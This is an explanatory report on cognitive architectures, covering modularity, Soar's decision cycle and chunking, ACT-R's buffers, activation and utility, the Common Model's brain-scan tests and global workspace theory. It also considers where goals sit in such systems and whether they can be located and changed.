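# Cognitive architectures: how minds and AI systems are built from specialised parts, and where their goals are

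## What architectures, modules and goals are

A cognitive architecture is the fixed structure of a mind or an AI system: its memories, its specialised parts, and the rules by which those parts exchange information and settle on one action. The term applies both to theories of the human mind and to working programs. Soar and ACT-R, two of the best-known examples, are programs that perform tasks and also proposals about how people think. Language agents also have architectures. These more recent programs call a language model repeatedly and give it memory, tools and a control loop.

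In a system built from specialised parts, each part works with only some of the available information, so the design has to bring the relevant information together in time for the system to act. The system also needs a goal. Designs differ in whether one part holds the goal, and in whether changing that part would change what the system pursues.

### Architecture and knowledge

*Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) takes the idea of an architecture from computer engineering. A computer's architecture is the hardware that makes it programmable: a memory, and a processor that repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. The same machine can keep an inventory or play a game, depending on what its memory contains. By analogy, a mind's architecture is whatever stays the same while its knowledge and tasks change. When a child learns the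 capital of Peru, the fact is new knowledge, but the memory that stores it and the limits on how fast the child can retrieve it are part of the architecture.

According to Newell and colleagues, a person's behaviour depends on their goal, the task environment and their knowledge, as well as their architecture. If the architecture worked perfectly, an observer could predict behaviour from the other three alone, because the person would do whatever their knowledge showed to be useful for the goal. Real architectures are imperfect, and their effects appear in slow responses, slips of the tongue, memory errors and perceptual illusions. On this view, much of psychology consists of cataloguing these effects.

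Under this division, the goal itself is outside the architecture, as are the system's other contents at a given moment. But the architecture determines whether there is a fixed place for goals, which parts can read what is stored there, and what happens when it changes.

### Newell's case for one theory of the whole mind

The push to build complete architectures came largely from Allen Newell, an AI pioneer who also studied human problem solving. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972), a commentary on the papers of a psychology symposium, Newell praised the individual experiments but doubted that their results would ever combine into a single account of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. He thought these questions never got settled. In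 one of his examples, people hear three items in the left ear and, at the same time, three in the right. They find it easier to report the items from one ear and then the other than to report them in simultaneous pairs. The psychologist Donald Broadbent had explained this by the time it takes to switch between channels. Hundreds of papers followed, and while Newell was preparing his remarks, *Science* published another explanation, based on how fast memories decay.

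Newell argued that people can do the same task by quite different methods. A psychologist can work out which method someone is using only by knowing the person's goal, the structure of the task, and the person's fixed mental machinery. Psychologists had models of parts of that machinery, but they lacked a model of what programmers call the control structure, which determines which operation comes next and under what conditions. Knowing that a programming language has operations such as addition and sine reveals little about what it can do unless one also knows how it sequences them. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's influential model of memory, for example, specified the memory stores but not the control structure, so a theorist could invent a new control scheme for every experiment.

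Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could write models complete enough to carry out the experimental task, study all of one complex task, such as chess, or build a single program that takes instructions for many different tasks and performs them. The third is close to what a cognitive architecture became. Newell knew of only one candidate for the control structure, the production system. It consists of if-then rules called production rules. Each rule acts when its conditions match the contents of working memory, the short-term store of what the system is currently acting on.

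In 1990 Newell made the case at book length, with Soar as his worked example. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) argued that he had not dealt adequately with the difficulties of the grand psychological theories of the 1930s, or with a problem it called irrelevant specification. A program needs many details filled in before it will run, and many of them are not claims about the mind, so the program may match human behaviour partly because of details that nobody meant as theory. This objection matters for an architecture meant to explain human thought, but much less for one built as engineering, where every detail that affects behaviour is part of the design.

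### What counts as a module

People have divided the mind into specialised parts since antiquity. In *Modularity*, Samuels (2026) distinguishes two ways to divide it. A horizontal division might have one faculty of judgement for both music and mathematics, while a vertical division would have a separate faculty for each. Most components of a cognitive architecture, such as its working memory or its procedure for choosing actions, are horizontal. The modules that psychologists argue about are usually vertical.

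The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of that argument in 1983. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) recounts, he listed nine marks of a module, including speed, automatic operation, a restricted subject matter and a characteristic pattern of breakdown. He treated another mark, informational encapsulation, as close to essential. An encapsulated module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes an input. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to a viewer who has measured them, because the visual system cannot use the viewer's knowledge that they are equal.

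How far perception is encapsulated remains in dispute. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence goes on to mention an axle and "peel" when it mentions an orange, which suggests that hearing draws on an understanding of the whole sentence. Other apparent exceptions have not held up. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who had thrown a light one, but the effect vanished in a follow-up where experimenters told participants to report only how far away the target looked. Effort had probably changed their judgement rather than their vision. Perception seems to be considerably, but not completely, encapsulated.

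Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, proposed a more general notion of a part. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions inside its subsystems are strong and those between subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The table below gives illustrative numbers, not Simon's, for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each entry is the rate at which one cubicle's temperature moves towards another's, per hour and per degree of difference between them.

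| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

The large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal, one block for each room. Writing *r* for an entry of the table and *T* for a temperature, each cubicle obeys

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A and at 16 and 14 in room B. After three hours the two cubicles in each room are within a few hundredths of a degree of each other, while the rooms still differ by 9.4 degrees. The difference between the rooms takes about ten days to fall below a tenth of a degree. Adding the equations for A1 and A2 shows that the average temperature of room A changes at a rate that depends only on the two rooms' averages. Simon attributed both properties to nearly decomposable systems in general.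 In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way.

Simon also had a reason for expecting complex things to be built like this. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts. One of them puts together stable sub-assemblies of ten; the other's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption at each part, Simon reckoned that the second man needs about four thousand times as long per watch. (A fuller count gives nearer two thousand, which leaves the moral intact.)

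Programmers use "module" in a third sense, for a part that the rest of the program can reach only through a stated interface, which lists the requests the part accepts and the answers it returns. A programmer can rewrite the inside of a route planner without touching anything else, as long as it still takes a destination and returns a route. An interface sets the form of the information exchanged but need not limit its amount. A planner that queries every other part a thousand times a second may have a perfectly good interface, but it is neither encapsulated in Fodor's sense nor weakly coupled in Simon's. In all three senses, a module is a part with its own function and internal workings that exchanges only limited information with the others. This report uses "module" in that broad sense unless it specifies a narrower one.

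### Fodor's argument and the integration problem

Fodor thought that perception and language were modular and that thinking was not. He argued that what he called central systems, which settle what a person believes, may draw on anything the person knows. Someone wondering whether the bus is late may use the time, the weather, or a half-remembered news item about a strike, and no one could have listed the relevant facts beforehand. Fodor called such processes isotropic. He also called them "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because how well the evidence supports a belief depends partly on how simple and conservative the whole body of beliefs would be with that belief included. An encapsulated module cannot draw on everything the person knows or take the whole body of beliefs into account, so it cannot settle beliefs. The central systems are therefore not modular. Fodor was gloomy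 about what this meant for cognitive science, because he held that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

For someone building a mind, the same argument describes an engineering problem called the integration problem, which is how to get specialised parts to share relevant information and produce one coherent course of action. The system is too slow to act if every part checks all the available information, but if the designer fixes in advance which parts can share information, the system will eventually miss a fact that matters.

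Defenders of massive modularity, notably Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers, reply that the whole mind is modular, including reasoning and planning. Carruthers relaxes Fodor's definition, under which a module can use no outside information while it works, and allows a module to use some outside information but not all of it. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, go further and make functional specialisation the central feature of a module, which they think most critics of massive modularity had failed to address. Fodor's argument fails against modules defined this loosely, but the reply does not refute his original claim that central thought isn't made of strictly encapsulated parts.

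The positive arguments for massive modularity are weaker than the defensive ones. Carruthers reasons that a process that had to search everything a person knows would never finish, so each process must be cut off from some of that knowledge. But a process can have access to all of it without searching all of it, just as a reader with access to a whole library need not open every book. Carruthers also argues that evolution can only improve a complex mind if it can modify the parts separately, which is similar to Simon's point about the watchmakers. Critics answer that many biological traits cannot change separately, and that the sizes of different brain areas seem to be among them.

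A thoroughly modular mind would still need some way to route information to the right module and to combine results from different domains. The psychologist Clark Barrett suggests that modules post their outputs in a common pool and that each module responds only to the outputs that fit it, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules. Carruthers proposes that language combines the results. Builders of artificial systems have had to propose mechanisms of the same kind and then test whether they work.

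### The range of designs

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated that researchers had built around three hundred cognitive architectures. They examined 84, of which 49 were still active. A few aim at general intelligence. Others concentrate on one ability, such as attention or emotion, and some do a single job, such as MusiCog, which composes and interprets music, and ARDIS, which inspects surfaces.

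The survey sorts architectures by how they represent knowledge. Symbolic architectures use explicit symbols and rules. They plan and reason well, but they cope poorly with a changing environment, and someone has to write their initial knowledge by hand. Emergent architectures resemble neural networks and spread knowledge across many simple connected units. They learn and adapt, but they are hard for people to interpret, and new learning can damage what they learned before. Hybrid architectures combine the two approaches and form the largest group. In several robots, a symbolic planner decides what to do while neural networks or similar methods process the camera images. SAL joins two complete architectures, using ACT-R to guide the learning of Leabra, a brain-inspired network model.

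The labels are rough. Designers had labelled only 34 of the 84 architectures themselves, and earlier surveys disagreed about Soar and ACT-R, some calling them symbolic and others hybrid. The trade-off behind the labels still matters for goals, because a goal written as a symbol is easy to find and overwrite, while one spread across a network may be hard to find or overwrite.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also caution against confusing an architecture with the agents built on it. Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors that Soar itself lacks, and published descriptions often leave unclear whether an ability comes from the architecture or the agent. So a goal store found in one robot may not be part of the architecture it was built on. Their survey excluded deep learning because they judged that it was not yet a unified framework. Ten years later, the most capable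 AI systems are trained networks and programs built around them, so any account of where goals are has to include these systems.

### Stored goals, evaluators and behavioural goals

Newell and colleagues define a goal as knowledge of a desired condition together with a commitment to govern behaviour so as to obtain it. A note in a drawer that reads "go to room 14" contains the knowledge but not the commitment. People discussing AI systems use the word "goal" more loosely, for at least three different things.

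A *stored goal* is a representation of an outcome, in symbols, text or network activity, that steers which actions the system chooses. An *evaluator* is a part, such as a reward, cost or value function, that scores states or actions. A *behavioural goal* is the outcome that best explains and predicts what a system does, whether or not any part represents it.

In a thermostat, the stored goal, the evaluator and the condition the device holds steady nearly coincide. The dial setting, say 20 degrees, is a minimal stored goal, and the comparison between the setting and the sensor reading is a crude evaluator with two outputs, "too cold" and "warm enough". The device holds steady the temperature at the sensor, which can differ from the temperature of the room. If a lamp beneath the sensor warms it, the room may settle at 16 degrees with the dial still at 20. An observer could discover what the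 device holds steady by moving the lamp around, without opening the case.

A conventional chess program uses its evaluator to choose moves. It looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it finds and plays towards the best score, usually without a stored description of a target position. If the programmer has set the value of pawns too high, the program will pursue pawns and lose games. Its behavioural goal is then closer to winning pawns than to winning at chess, whatever the programmer intended. If the sign of every score were reversed, the same search would play to lose.

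People have goals in all three senses, and these often conflict. Someone may have resolved to save money, yet enjoy spending it and do so every weekend. The resolution is a stored goal, the enjoyment comes from something like an evaluator, and a friend who predicts next weekend's spending from the past ten weekends is relying on the behavioural goal. Some of a person's stored goals are easy to change from outside. For example, a traveller who is told that a meeting has moved will go to the new place. But nobody knows of a part that could be adjusted to remove a person's taste for spending without changing the rest of the person.

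A goal is *locatable* if one can identify the part whose state determines which outcome the system pursues. It is *controllable* if one can change it by changing an identified part, with the system's competence left intact. The second condition is stricter. In end-to-end training, engineers train a whole system on one objective without prescribing what its internal parts do. The resulting system might keep its goal in the same connections as its skills, and an investigator who found those connections could still be unable to change the goal without ruining the skills. Testing either condition involves observing behaviour, because reading the contents of a part called "goal" establishes very little until someone has changed them and watched what the system does next.

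### A delivery robot changes course

Suppose a robot that delivers parcels in an office building is heading for room 12 with a low battery. When it is midway down the corridor, someone changes the destination to room 14, a little farther on. Which part of the robot must change, and will its behaviour change as a result?

Suppose the robot stores its destination in one memory location and planned its route when it set off. Overwriting the destination changes the stored goal, but the robot may still go to room 12 because the part that steers is following the old route. If the robot replans every second, the new destination takes effect almost at once. A routine that monitors the battery may also be able to interrupt everything else and send the robot to its charger, so that for the next half hour the outcome that best predicts its movements is reaching the charger. Or the robot may weigh a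 late delivery against the risk of running out of power in the corridor, in which case the decision depends on its evaluator. That decision also takes integration, because it needs both the distance to room 14 and the state of the battery, which are held in different parts. A robot trained end to end to act on camera images and spoken requests may have no destination entry to overwrite, so a person can only ask for room 14 and see where it goes.

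The destination counts as controllable only if changing an identified part makes the robot arrive at room 14, and the robot still steers round people, gets through doors and recharges before the battery runs out on the way.

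## Soar and ACT-R: a shared working memory and one choice per cycle

The delivery robot had to weigh the distance to room 14 against its battery charge, and different parts of the robot held those two facts. Soar and ACT-R, the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures, combine such facts in broadly the same way. Specialised parts work in parallel and put their results in a shared working memory. Production rules respond to its contents, and the architecture chooses one step per cycle. Soar and ACT-R differ in how much working memory can hold and in what happens when the rules don't determine the next step.

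### Soar's decision cycle

Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, uses a task that readers can try themselves to show how Soar's parts work together. The task is to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and recall when you last saw the sister of the person it now names. In a Soar agent that James Boggs built for this task, rules parse each instruction and look up the words in semantic memory, a long-term store of facts. The rules then send a command to a spatial-visual system, which forms the image, rotates it and returns the word "MOM". Other rules find the mother's sister in semantic memory and search episodic memory, a record of the agent's experiences, for the most recent meeting with her. Because the spatial-visual system has no information about family and semantic memory cannot rotate images, each puts its result in working memory, where the rules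 can use it to make the next request.

The unit of activity in Soar is the operator, a single step such as adding two numbers, fetching a fact or moving a robot forward. In a simple production system, one rule fires at a time, and that rule specifies both when to act and what to do. Soar instead uses separate rules to propose operators, compare the proposals and carry out the selected operator.

The standard example in the Soar manual has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. If a robot arm moves the blocks, a cycle runs as follows.

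1. Input: perception and the long-term memories add new data to working memory, such as the fact that all three blocks are on the table.
2. Elaboration: rules add what follows from the data, for example that a block with nothing on top of it is clear.
3. Proposal and evaluation: rules propose the operators that fit the situation. Each of the three clear blocks could go on either of the other two, which makes six proposals. Further rules create preferences among them. In Laird's version of the task, one rule rejects any move of a block that is already part of the tower.
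4. Selection: a fixed procedure goes through the preferences and selects one operator.
5. Application: the rules for that operator fire and change working memory or create a command for the arm.
6. Output: the command goes to the arm, and the cycle starts again.

Elaboration, proposal and evaluation overlap in practice. All rules whose conditions match fire in parallel, and what they add to working memory may trigger more rules. Soar selects an operator only once no more rules fire.

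Soar keeps conclusions and proposals only as long as the conditions behind them hold. If someone puts a book on block B, Soar removes from working memory the conclusion that B is clear, along with every proposal to move B. The changes made by applying an operator have to last longer. Moving B onto C requires C to be clear, but the move makes C no longer clear, so the change would undo itself if it lapsed with its conditions. Soar therefore keeps such changes until another operator removes them. While applying an operator, Soar also rechecks the preferences and drops the operator at once if it is no longer the best choice.

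The selection procedure is the same for every agent and every task. If the rules require an operator, the procedure selects it, unless they also prohibit it or require another. If no operator is required, the procedure discards candidates that a rule has prohibited or rejected, and then any that are worse than another candidate. If any are marked "best", it keeps only those, and it drops those marked "worst". If several remain and the rules treat them as equally good, it picks one at random. The manual's program chooses its opening move this way, from all six possibilities. Only moving B onto C begins a two-move solution, so the program usually has to undo some of its work.

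Soar agents can also learn preferences from reward. Some evaluation rules give an operator a number that estimates the future reward it will bring. After each step, the architecture adjusts that number using the reward received and the estimate for the next operator. These learned numbers evaluate operators, but they affect the choice only when the symbolic preferences do not determine it. A robot can therefore learn by trial and error how fast to approach an object, while a handwritten rule rejects any move that would cause a collision.

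### Impasses and substates

Sometimes the preferences do not single out an operator, or no rule can carry out the selected one. Soar treats this failure as an impasse, whereas many AI programs would choose at random or stop. Laird distinguishes three kinds of impasse.

| Impasse | What has gone wrong | What would resolve it | What Soar can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State no-change | No rule proposes an operator | A new proposal | A proposal rule |
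| Operator tie or conflict | The preferences among several operators are too few or contradictory | More preferences | An evaluation rule |
| Operator no-change | The same operator stays selected, usually because no rule can carry it out | Steps that carry it out | An application rule |

The manual's detailed list also includes constraint failure, in which the rules require two operators at once or both require and prohibit the same one. Adding preferences cannot resolve this, so some of the conflicting preferences must be removed.

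At an impasse the architecture creates a substate, a new part of working memory that contains a description of the problem and a link to everything in the state above it. The ordinary decision cycle then runs in the substate too. Suppose the programmer had not marked the six opening moves in the blocks program as equally good. The moves would tie, and the agent can then use the substate to try each one on an internal model of the blocks. Only moving B onto C leaves the blocks one move from the goal. The substate produces a preference for that move, the architecture selects it, and everything in the substate except the result is deleted.

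Operator no-change impasses allow Soar to break large actions into small ones. If an agent selects a "move block" operator that no rule can carry out directly, rules in the substate may propose picking the block up and putting it down. Picking it up may in turn lead to a further substate with operators for positioning the arm and closing the gripper. The rules that match at the time determine these steps, not a stored plan. The same impasse arises when an action takes time in the outside world, and the agent then usually waits.

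The higher states stay active throughout. If an agent is deliberating over which of several blocks to move and a person takes away all but one, the proposals to move the others disappear. The agent then selects the one remaining operator, and the deliberation ends. Substates can reach the sensors and motors only through the top state, where rules can monitor all interaction with the outside world.

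Impasses are also Soar's main way of handling the integration problem. On an ordinary cycle, the rules match only what is already in working memory. This is fast, but keeping everything there would be slow because matching time rises sharply with the size of working memory. When the rules fail to decide, the agent can search its long-term memories, plan ahead or ask someone. But an impasse arises only when knowledge is missing or contradictory. If the rules clearly favour a bad operator, Soar selects it without deliberation and may not retrieve a fact from semantic memory that would have changed the decision. Fodor's worry about facts that nobody could have listed in advance applies to this case.

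### Chunking

Deliberation in a substate is slow, so Soar saves the outcome as a new rule. This learning mechanism, called chunking, starts automatically whenever a substate produces a result. Soar finds the rule that created the result and identifies the working memory items that rule tested. Items that belong to a higher state become conditions of the new rule. For items that arose inside the substate, Soar repeats the process with the rules that created them, until only items from higher states remain. The result becomes the new rule's action.

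In the blocks example, the new rule's conditions would include the desired tower, the blocks' current positions and the proposal to move B onto C, but not the blocks' colours, because no step in the reasoning depended on colour. Soar also replaces particular blocks with variables where it can, so the rule may apply to a tower of other blocks. The next time the same situation comes up, the rule fires during evaluation and there is no tie.

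Laird describes the current version of chunking as correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, so a learned rule can still be wrong if that reasoning was wrong. For example, if an agent's internal model wrongly predicts that a block will balance, chunking can turn the error into a rule, and the agent will then repeat it without the deliberation that might have exposed it. Chunking also requires the decisions in a substate to be deterministic, so Soar does not use it when numerical preferences determined those decisions.

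### ACT-R's buffers and its single rule

ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues, is mainly a theory of human thought, and its restrictions are part of the theory. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes modules that work in parallel, including ones for vision, controlling the hands, retrieving facts from declarative memory, and keeping track of the current goal. Each module communicates through a buffer that holds one chunk, a small bundle of related information such as "8 + 4 = 12". (In Soar, a chunk is a learned rule.) The visual module may be processing the whole scene, but its buffer contains only the object the person is attending to.

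A central production system matches its rules against the buffers and cannot access anything else inside the modules. Several rules may match at once, but only one fires. That rule changes the buffers or sends requests to the modules, and the next cycle begins. Each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, an estimate that several other architectures share. Anderson and colleagues compare the modules to Fodor's because the rest of the system has no access to most of what happens inside them.

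If only one rule can fire at a time, two simultaneous tasks should sometimes delay each other. In an experiment by Schumacher and colleagues, people learned to say whether a tone was low, middle or high, and to press a key showing where something had appeared on a screen. The tasks took 445 and 279 milliseconds when done separately, and 456 and 283 when done at once, so there was almost no delay. An ACT-R model reproduces this result because a tone takes longer to detect than a position, and the two tasks need the rule system at different moments.

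ACT-R predicts a delay of at most 50 milliseconds, the time one rule takes to fire, when a person does two well-practised tasks at once that use different senses and different muscles. Hazeltine and colleagues later found that some interference between such tasks remained after long practice. They thought the delay was most likely 20 to 40 milliseconds when the timing was at its worst. This fits the prediction, although they argued against a central bottleneck. Hazeltine later co-wrote an article that argued for one. Anderson and colleagues accept that some direct links between modules probably bypass the rules, and that ACT-R may need to include them.

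### Activation and utility

Numbers determine which fact ACT-R retrieves and which rule it fires. Every chunk in declarative memory has a base-level activation, which rises each time the agent uses the chunk and decays in between:

B = ln Σⱼ tⱼ^(−d)

Here tⱼ is the time in seconds since the jth use, and d is a decay rate that modellers usually set to 0.5. For a fact that the agent used 1, 4 and 25 seconds ago, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, and B is about 0.53. After another minute without use, B falls to about −1.02. The formula comes from a study of how well an item's past occurrences predict that a person will need it again.

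A chunk's total activation also depends on cues in the current context, and each cue contributes less when more facts are linked to it. The agent can retrieve a chunk only if its activation, plus some random noise, exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0, a typical noise setting of 0.4 and no activation from context, the chance of retrieving the fact in the example drops from 79% to 7% over that minute. Retrieval also takes longer when activation is low.

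In one test of these formulas, people practised recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. They were slower when they had learned three facts about the hippie and three about the park than when they had learned one about each. In the model, with the settings Anderson and colleagues use, the extra facts double the retrieval time, and offsetting this takes a little over four times as much practice. The model's predictions correlated with the measured times at 0.986 after the researchers fitted two numbers, which set only the scale and starting point of the times.

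Rules compete in a similar way, through a number called utility. The 2004 paper defines it as

U = PG − C

where P is the estimated probability that using the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the expected cost, usually in time. The agent learns P and C from its record with the rule. Later versions of ACT-R instead adjust a single number after each reward:

U ← U + α(R − U)

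R is the reward credited to the rule and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2 and a rule with a utility of 2 earns a reward of 7, its utility rises to 3. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, classes the current method as temporal-difference learning and notes that a reward updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward. The change makes the system slower to redirect. Under the old formula, lowering G makes the agent favour rules that take less time at once. Under the new one, each rule's utility already includes the value of the goal, so the agent has to relearn those utilities from new rewards.

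The formulas for base-level activation and for choosing between rules are both in the 2004 paper. The probability of choosing rule i is

e^(Uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ e^(Uⱼ/t)

where t sets the amount of noise. If two rules have utilities of 2 and 1 and t is 0.5, the first fires about 88% of the time. Modellers often give the noise in each separate utility, s, instead. Comparing two rules combines the noise of both, so t = √2·s, and an s of 0.5 gives the first rule about 80%.

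The noise helps ACT-R match a quirk in how people choose. In a 1964 experiment, people guessed which of two buttons would light up, one of which lit up on 90% of trials. Someone who always chose that button would be right 90% of the time, but people tend to choose each option about as often as it succeeds. After enough trials, the ACT-R model would choose the likelier button 86% of the time and so be right on about 79% of trials.

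### Production compilation

ACT-R also learns new rules by merging pairs that fire one after the other, a process called production compilation. Suppose someone has memorised a list that pairs the word "vanilla" with the number 7. At first, one rule responds to the word by requesting the matching number from memory, and a second rule types the number retrieved. Production compilation combines them into a new rule that includes the retrieved fact, so it types 7 as soon as the person reads "vanilla", without retrieving the number from memory.

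The mechanism can't merge two rules if the second has to wait for something from the outside world. A rule that asks the visual module to read a word must stay separate from the rule that responds to the word, or the model would respond as if it had read a word it hadn't. New rules are also adopted gradually. In the 2004 version, a new rule's estimated chance of success starts at zero and moves 5% of the remaining distance towards that of the first of its two parent rules each time the pair fires again, so it takes about 14 repetitions to get halfway.

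Anderson and colleagues tested compilation together with the rest of ACT-R on a simulated naval radar task, in which people identify aircraft and enter the results through changing menus. Sixteen people memorised written instructions and then practised for two days. They identified about 12 of a possible 32 aircraft in the first six-minute session and about 30 in the last. The model received the same instructions in simplified English, along with general rules for following instructions. At first, it took 1.74 seconds to press the final key, because it retrieved the relevant instruction, failed to remember where the command was and searched the menu. With practice, compilation removed these steps and the time fell to 0.30 seconds. The model's times were close to the participants' at every stage of the task.

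This comes close to the single program for many tasks that Newell asked for in 1972. It also partly answers the complaint about irrelevant specification, because the researchers did not write rules specifically for the radar task. They fitted only two numbers to the data and took the others from earlier work. However, they assumed that people remembered the instructions perfectly, and someone still had to translate these from English into a form the model could process.

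### How the two designs compare

ACT-R and Soar both limit each cycle to one deliberate step. In ACT-R that step is a single rule, while in Soar it is an operator, to which many rules may contribute. Laird considers the organisation of working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between them. An ACT-R agent has only its fixed buffers, so it often has to store an intermediate result in declarative memory and retrieve it later. Some designers add special buffers for tasks such as language processing. Soar sets no limit on working memory, which makes complex agents easier to build but less likely to show the lapses of human short-term memory.

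Soar and ACT-R also learn rules at different speeds. A Soar agent can use a new rule the next time it applies, while an ACT-R agent has to create the same rule repeatedly before that rule competes with the old ones. Researchers trying to match human learning closely in Soar had to modify it to require repetition too.

Both architectures have what Laird calls a "wall" between the agent's data and its metadata. The data are the facts, rules and current contents of working memory, which the agent's rules can use. The metadata are numbers, such as activation and utility, that the architecture maintains and uses for retrieval, choice and learning. Rules cannot read or change these numbers directly, though an agent can raise a fact's activation by rehearsing it, or notice that a retrieval was slow. Laird suggests that letting rules read activation might give an agent some sense of how far to trust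 a memory. He is warier of letting rules change the metadata, because that would interfere with the processes that maintain them.

The barrier prevents an agent from directly giving a favoured rule a higher utility. The agent can still influence the evaluator, because in both architectures rules can compute the reward from which utilities are learned. Rules can also read and change the agent's goals, which are ordinary contents of working memory in Soar and are held in a dedicated buffer in ACT-R.

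### The Common Model and the brain scans

In 2017, Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed the Common Model of Cognition, based on similarities between Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma. The model has five components: perception, action, working memory, procedural memory (which contains the rules or operators) and long-term memory for facts and experiences. The components communicate with each other through working memory, apart from a direct link between perception and action. The model has no separate modules for planning or language, which have to emerge from sequences of cycles.

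Stocco, Sibert and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, tested whether the brain has the layout described by the Common Model. The model's three proposers co-wrote the paper. The researchers used functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, from 200 people doing seven tasks. A follow-up paper by some of the same researchers describes these as six tasks covering seven areas of cognition. They matched each component of the model to a brain region, including the prefrontal cortex for working memory and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, for procedural memory. Then they compared the Common Model with six other ways of connecting the same five regions.

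The method, dynamic causal modelling, represents activity in the regions as

dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in each region, x is the timing of events in the task, and C specifies how those events drive activity. The matrix A contains the connection strengths between regions. Each proposed network allows some connections and sets the others to zero. The researchers fitted every network to the scans and used a Bayesian comparison, which penalises needless complexity, to find the network that best explained them.

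*The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) explains where the six rivals came from. Three are hubs, in which all traffic passes through a single memory (working, procedural or long-term). The procedural hub follows Anderson's own proposal. The other three are hierarchies, in which activity flows from perception through the memories to action, with procedural memory at a different point in each. The Common Model beat all six by a wide margin in every area of cognition. Sibert and colleagues found that it also best accounted for scans from 168 people at rest.

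The Common Model's closest rival is the working-memory hub. Sibert and colleagues describe the Common Model as roughly that hub plus a direct link between perception and action, so its outperforming the hub mostly supports the extra link. The scans are also too slow to show a single decision cycle, because the scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds, enough time for about 14 cycles of 50 milliseconds. The comparison tests how the regions are connected and provides little evidence about whether the brain uses production rules or selects one step at a time.

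Seven networks are also a small sample of the possibilities. Five regions have twenty possible one-way connections between them, which allow about a million different networks. *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data* (Hake, Sibert and Stocco, 2021) therefore analysed the same scans without choosing candidate networks beforehand, by testing whether past activity in one region improved predictions of activity in another. The resulting network agreed with the Common Model on 22 of 25 possible connections, counting each region's influence on itself, and was closer to it than to any of the rivals. It also had direct links from perception and action to long-term memory, which the Common Model lacks. These might let the brain record what a person sees and does without first passing it through working memory.

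Steffen and Sibert (2025) re-examined the original method in *Less Than the Sum of its Parts* and found a more serious problem. They repeated the comparison on 100 people doing one task, and the Common Model won again. They then tested whether it predicted activity in each region better than a flat line at the region's average. Its predictions were significantly better in 94 people for perception, 54 for working memory and 45 for action, but only 9 for procedural memory and 5 for long-term memory. The rival networks did about equally well on this measure.

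Steffen and Sibert do not conclude that long-term and procedural memory should be removed from the model. The basal ganglia are small, deep and hard to scan, and the method cannot detect a region that is equally active in every condition of an experiment. But the method relies on when each region acts on the others to tell one network from another, and predictions that miss a region's activity altogether contain no information about that timing. The scans therefore provide little evidence about long-term memory, or about procedural memory, which selects each step in both Soar and ACT-R.

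## Global workspace designs: modules that compete to broadcast

In Soar, any rule whose conditions match can add to working memory, and in ACT-R each module has its own buffer. Access to a global workspace is more limited, because its modules work in parallel and compete for a shared store that holds very little. The winner's content goes to all the modules. This eases the integration problem, because each module has to handle only one small stream of information from the rest of the system. It also means that a new goal has to enter the workspace before most of the system can act on it.

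### Baars's theatre

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988 as a theory of consciousness. In this theory, people are conscious of whatever their brains are broadcasting, but the mechanism can be useful in a machine whether or not that is true.

*In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) tries to explain why people can handle so little at once when the brain has an enormous number of specialised networks, most of them working at the same time. People can keep about seven unrelated items in mind, or about four if they cannot rehearse them, and they can follow only one story when a different one is played into each ear. Baars's answer is that this small store gives access to the large collection of networks, because whatever it holds is available to all of them.

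Baars compares this arrangement to a theatre, in which working memory is the stage and attention is a spotlight that lights part of it. Whatever is in the spotlight goes out to an audience of specialised processors in the dark, and those that can use it respond. Other processors, which Baars calls contexts, influence what happens on stage without appearing there. Baars (2005), in *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, gives a person's major goals as an example of what contexts maintain. These goals stay the same as the person walks from room to room, while the scene in the spotlight changes. On this account, long-standing goals mostly influence the workspace from outside it.

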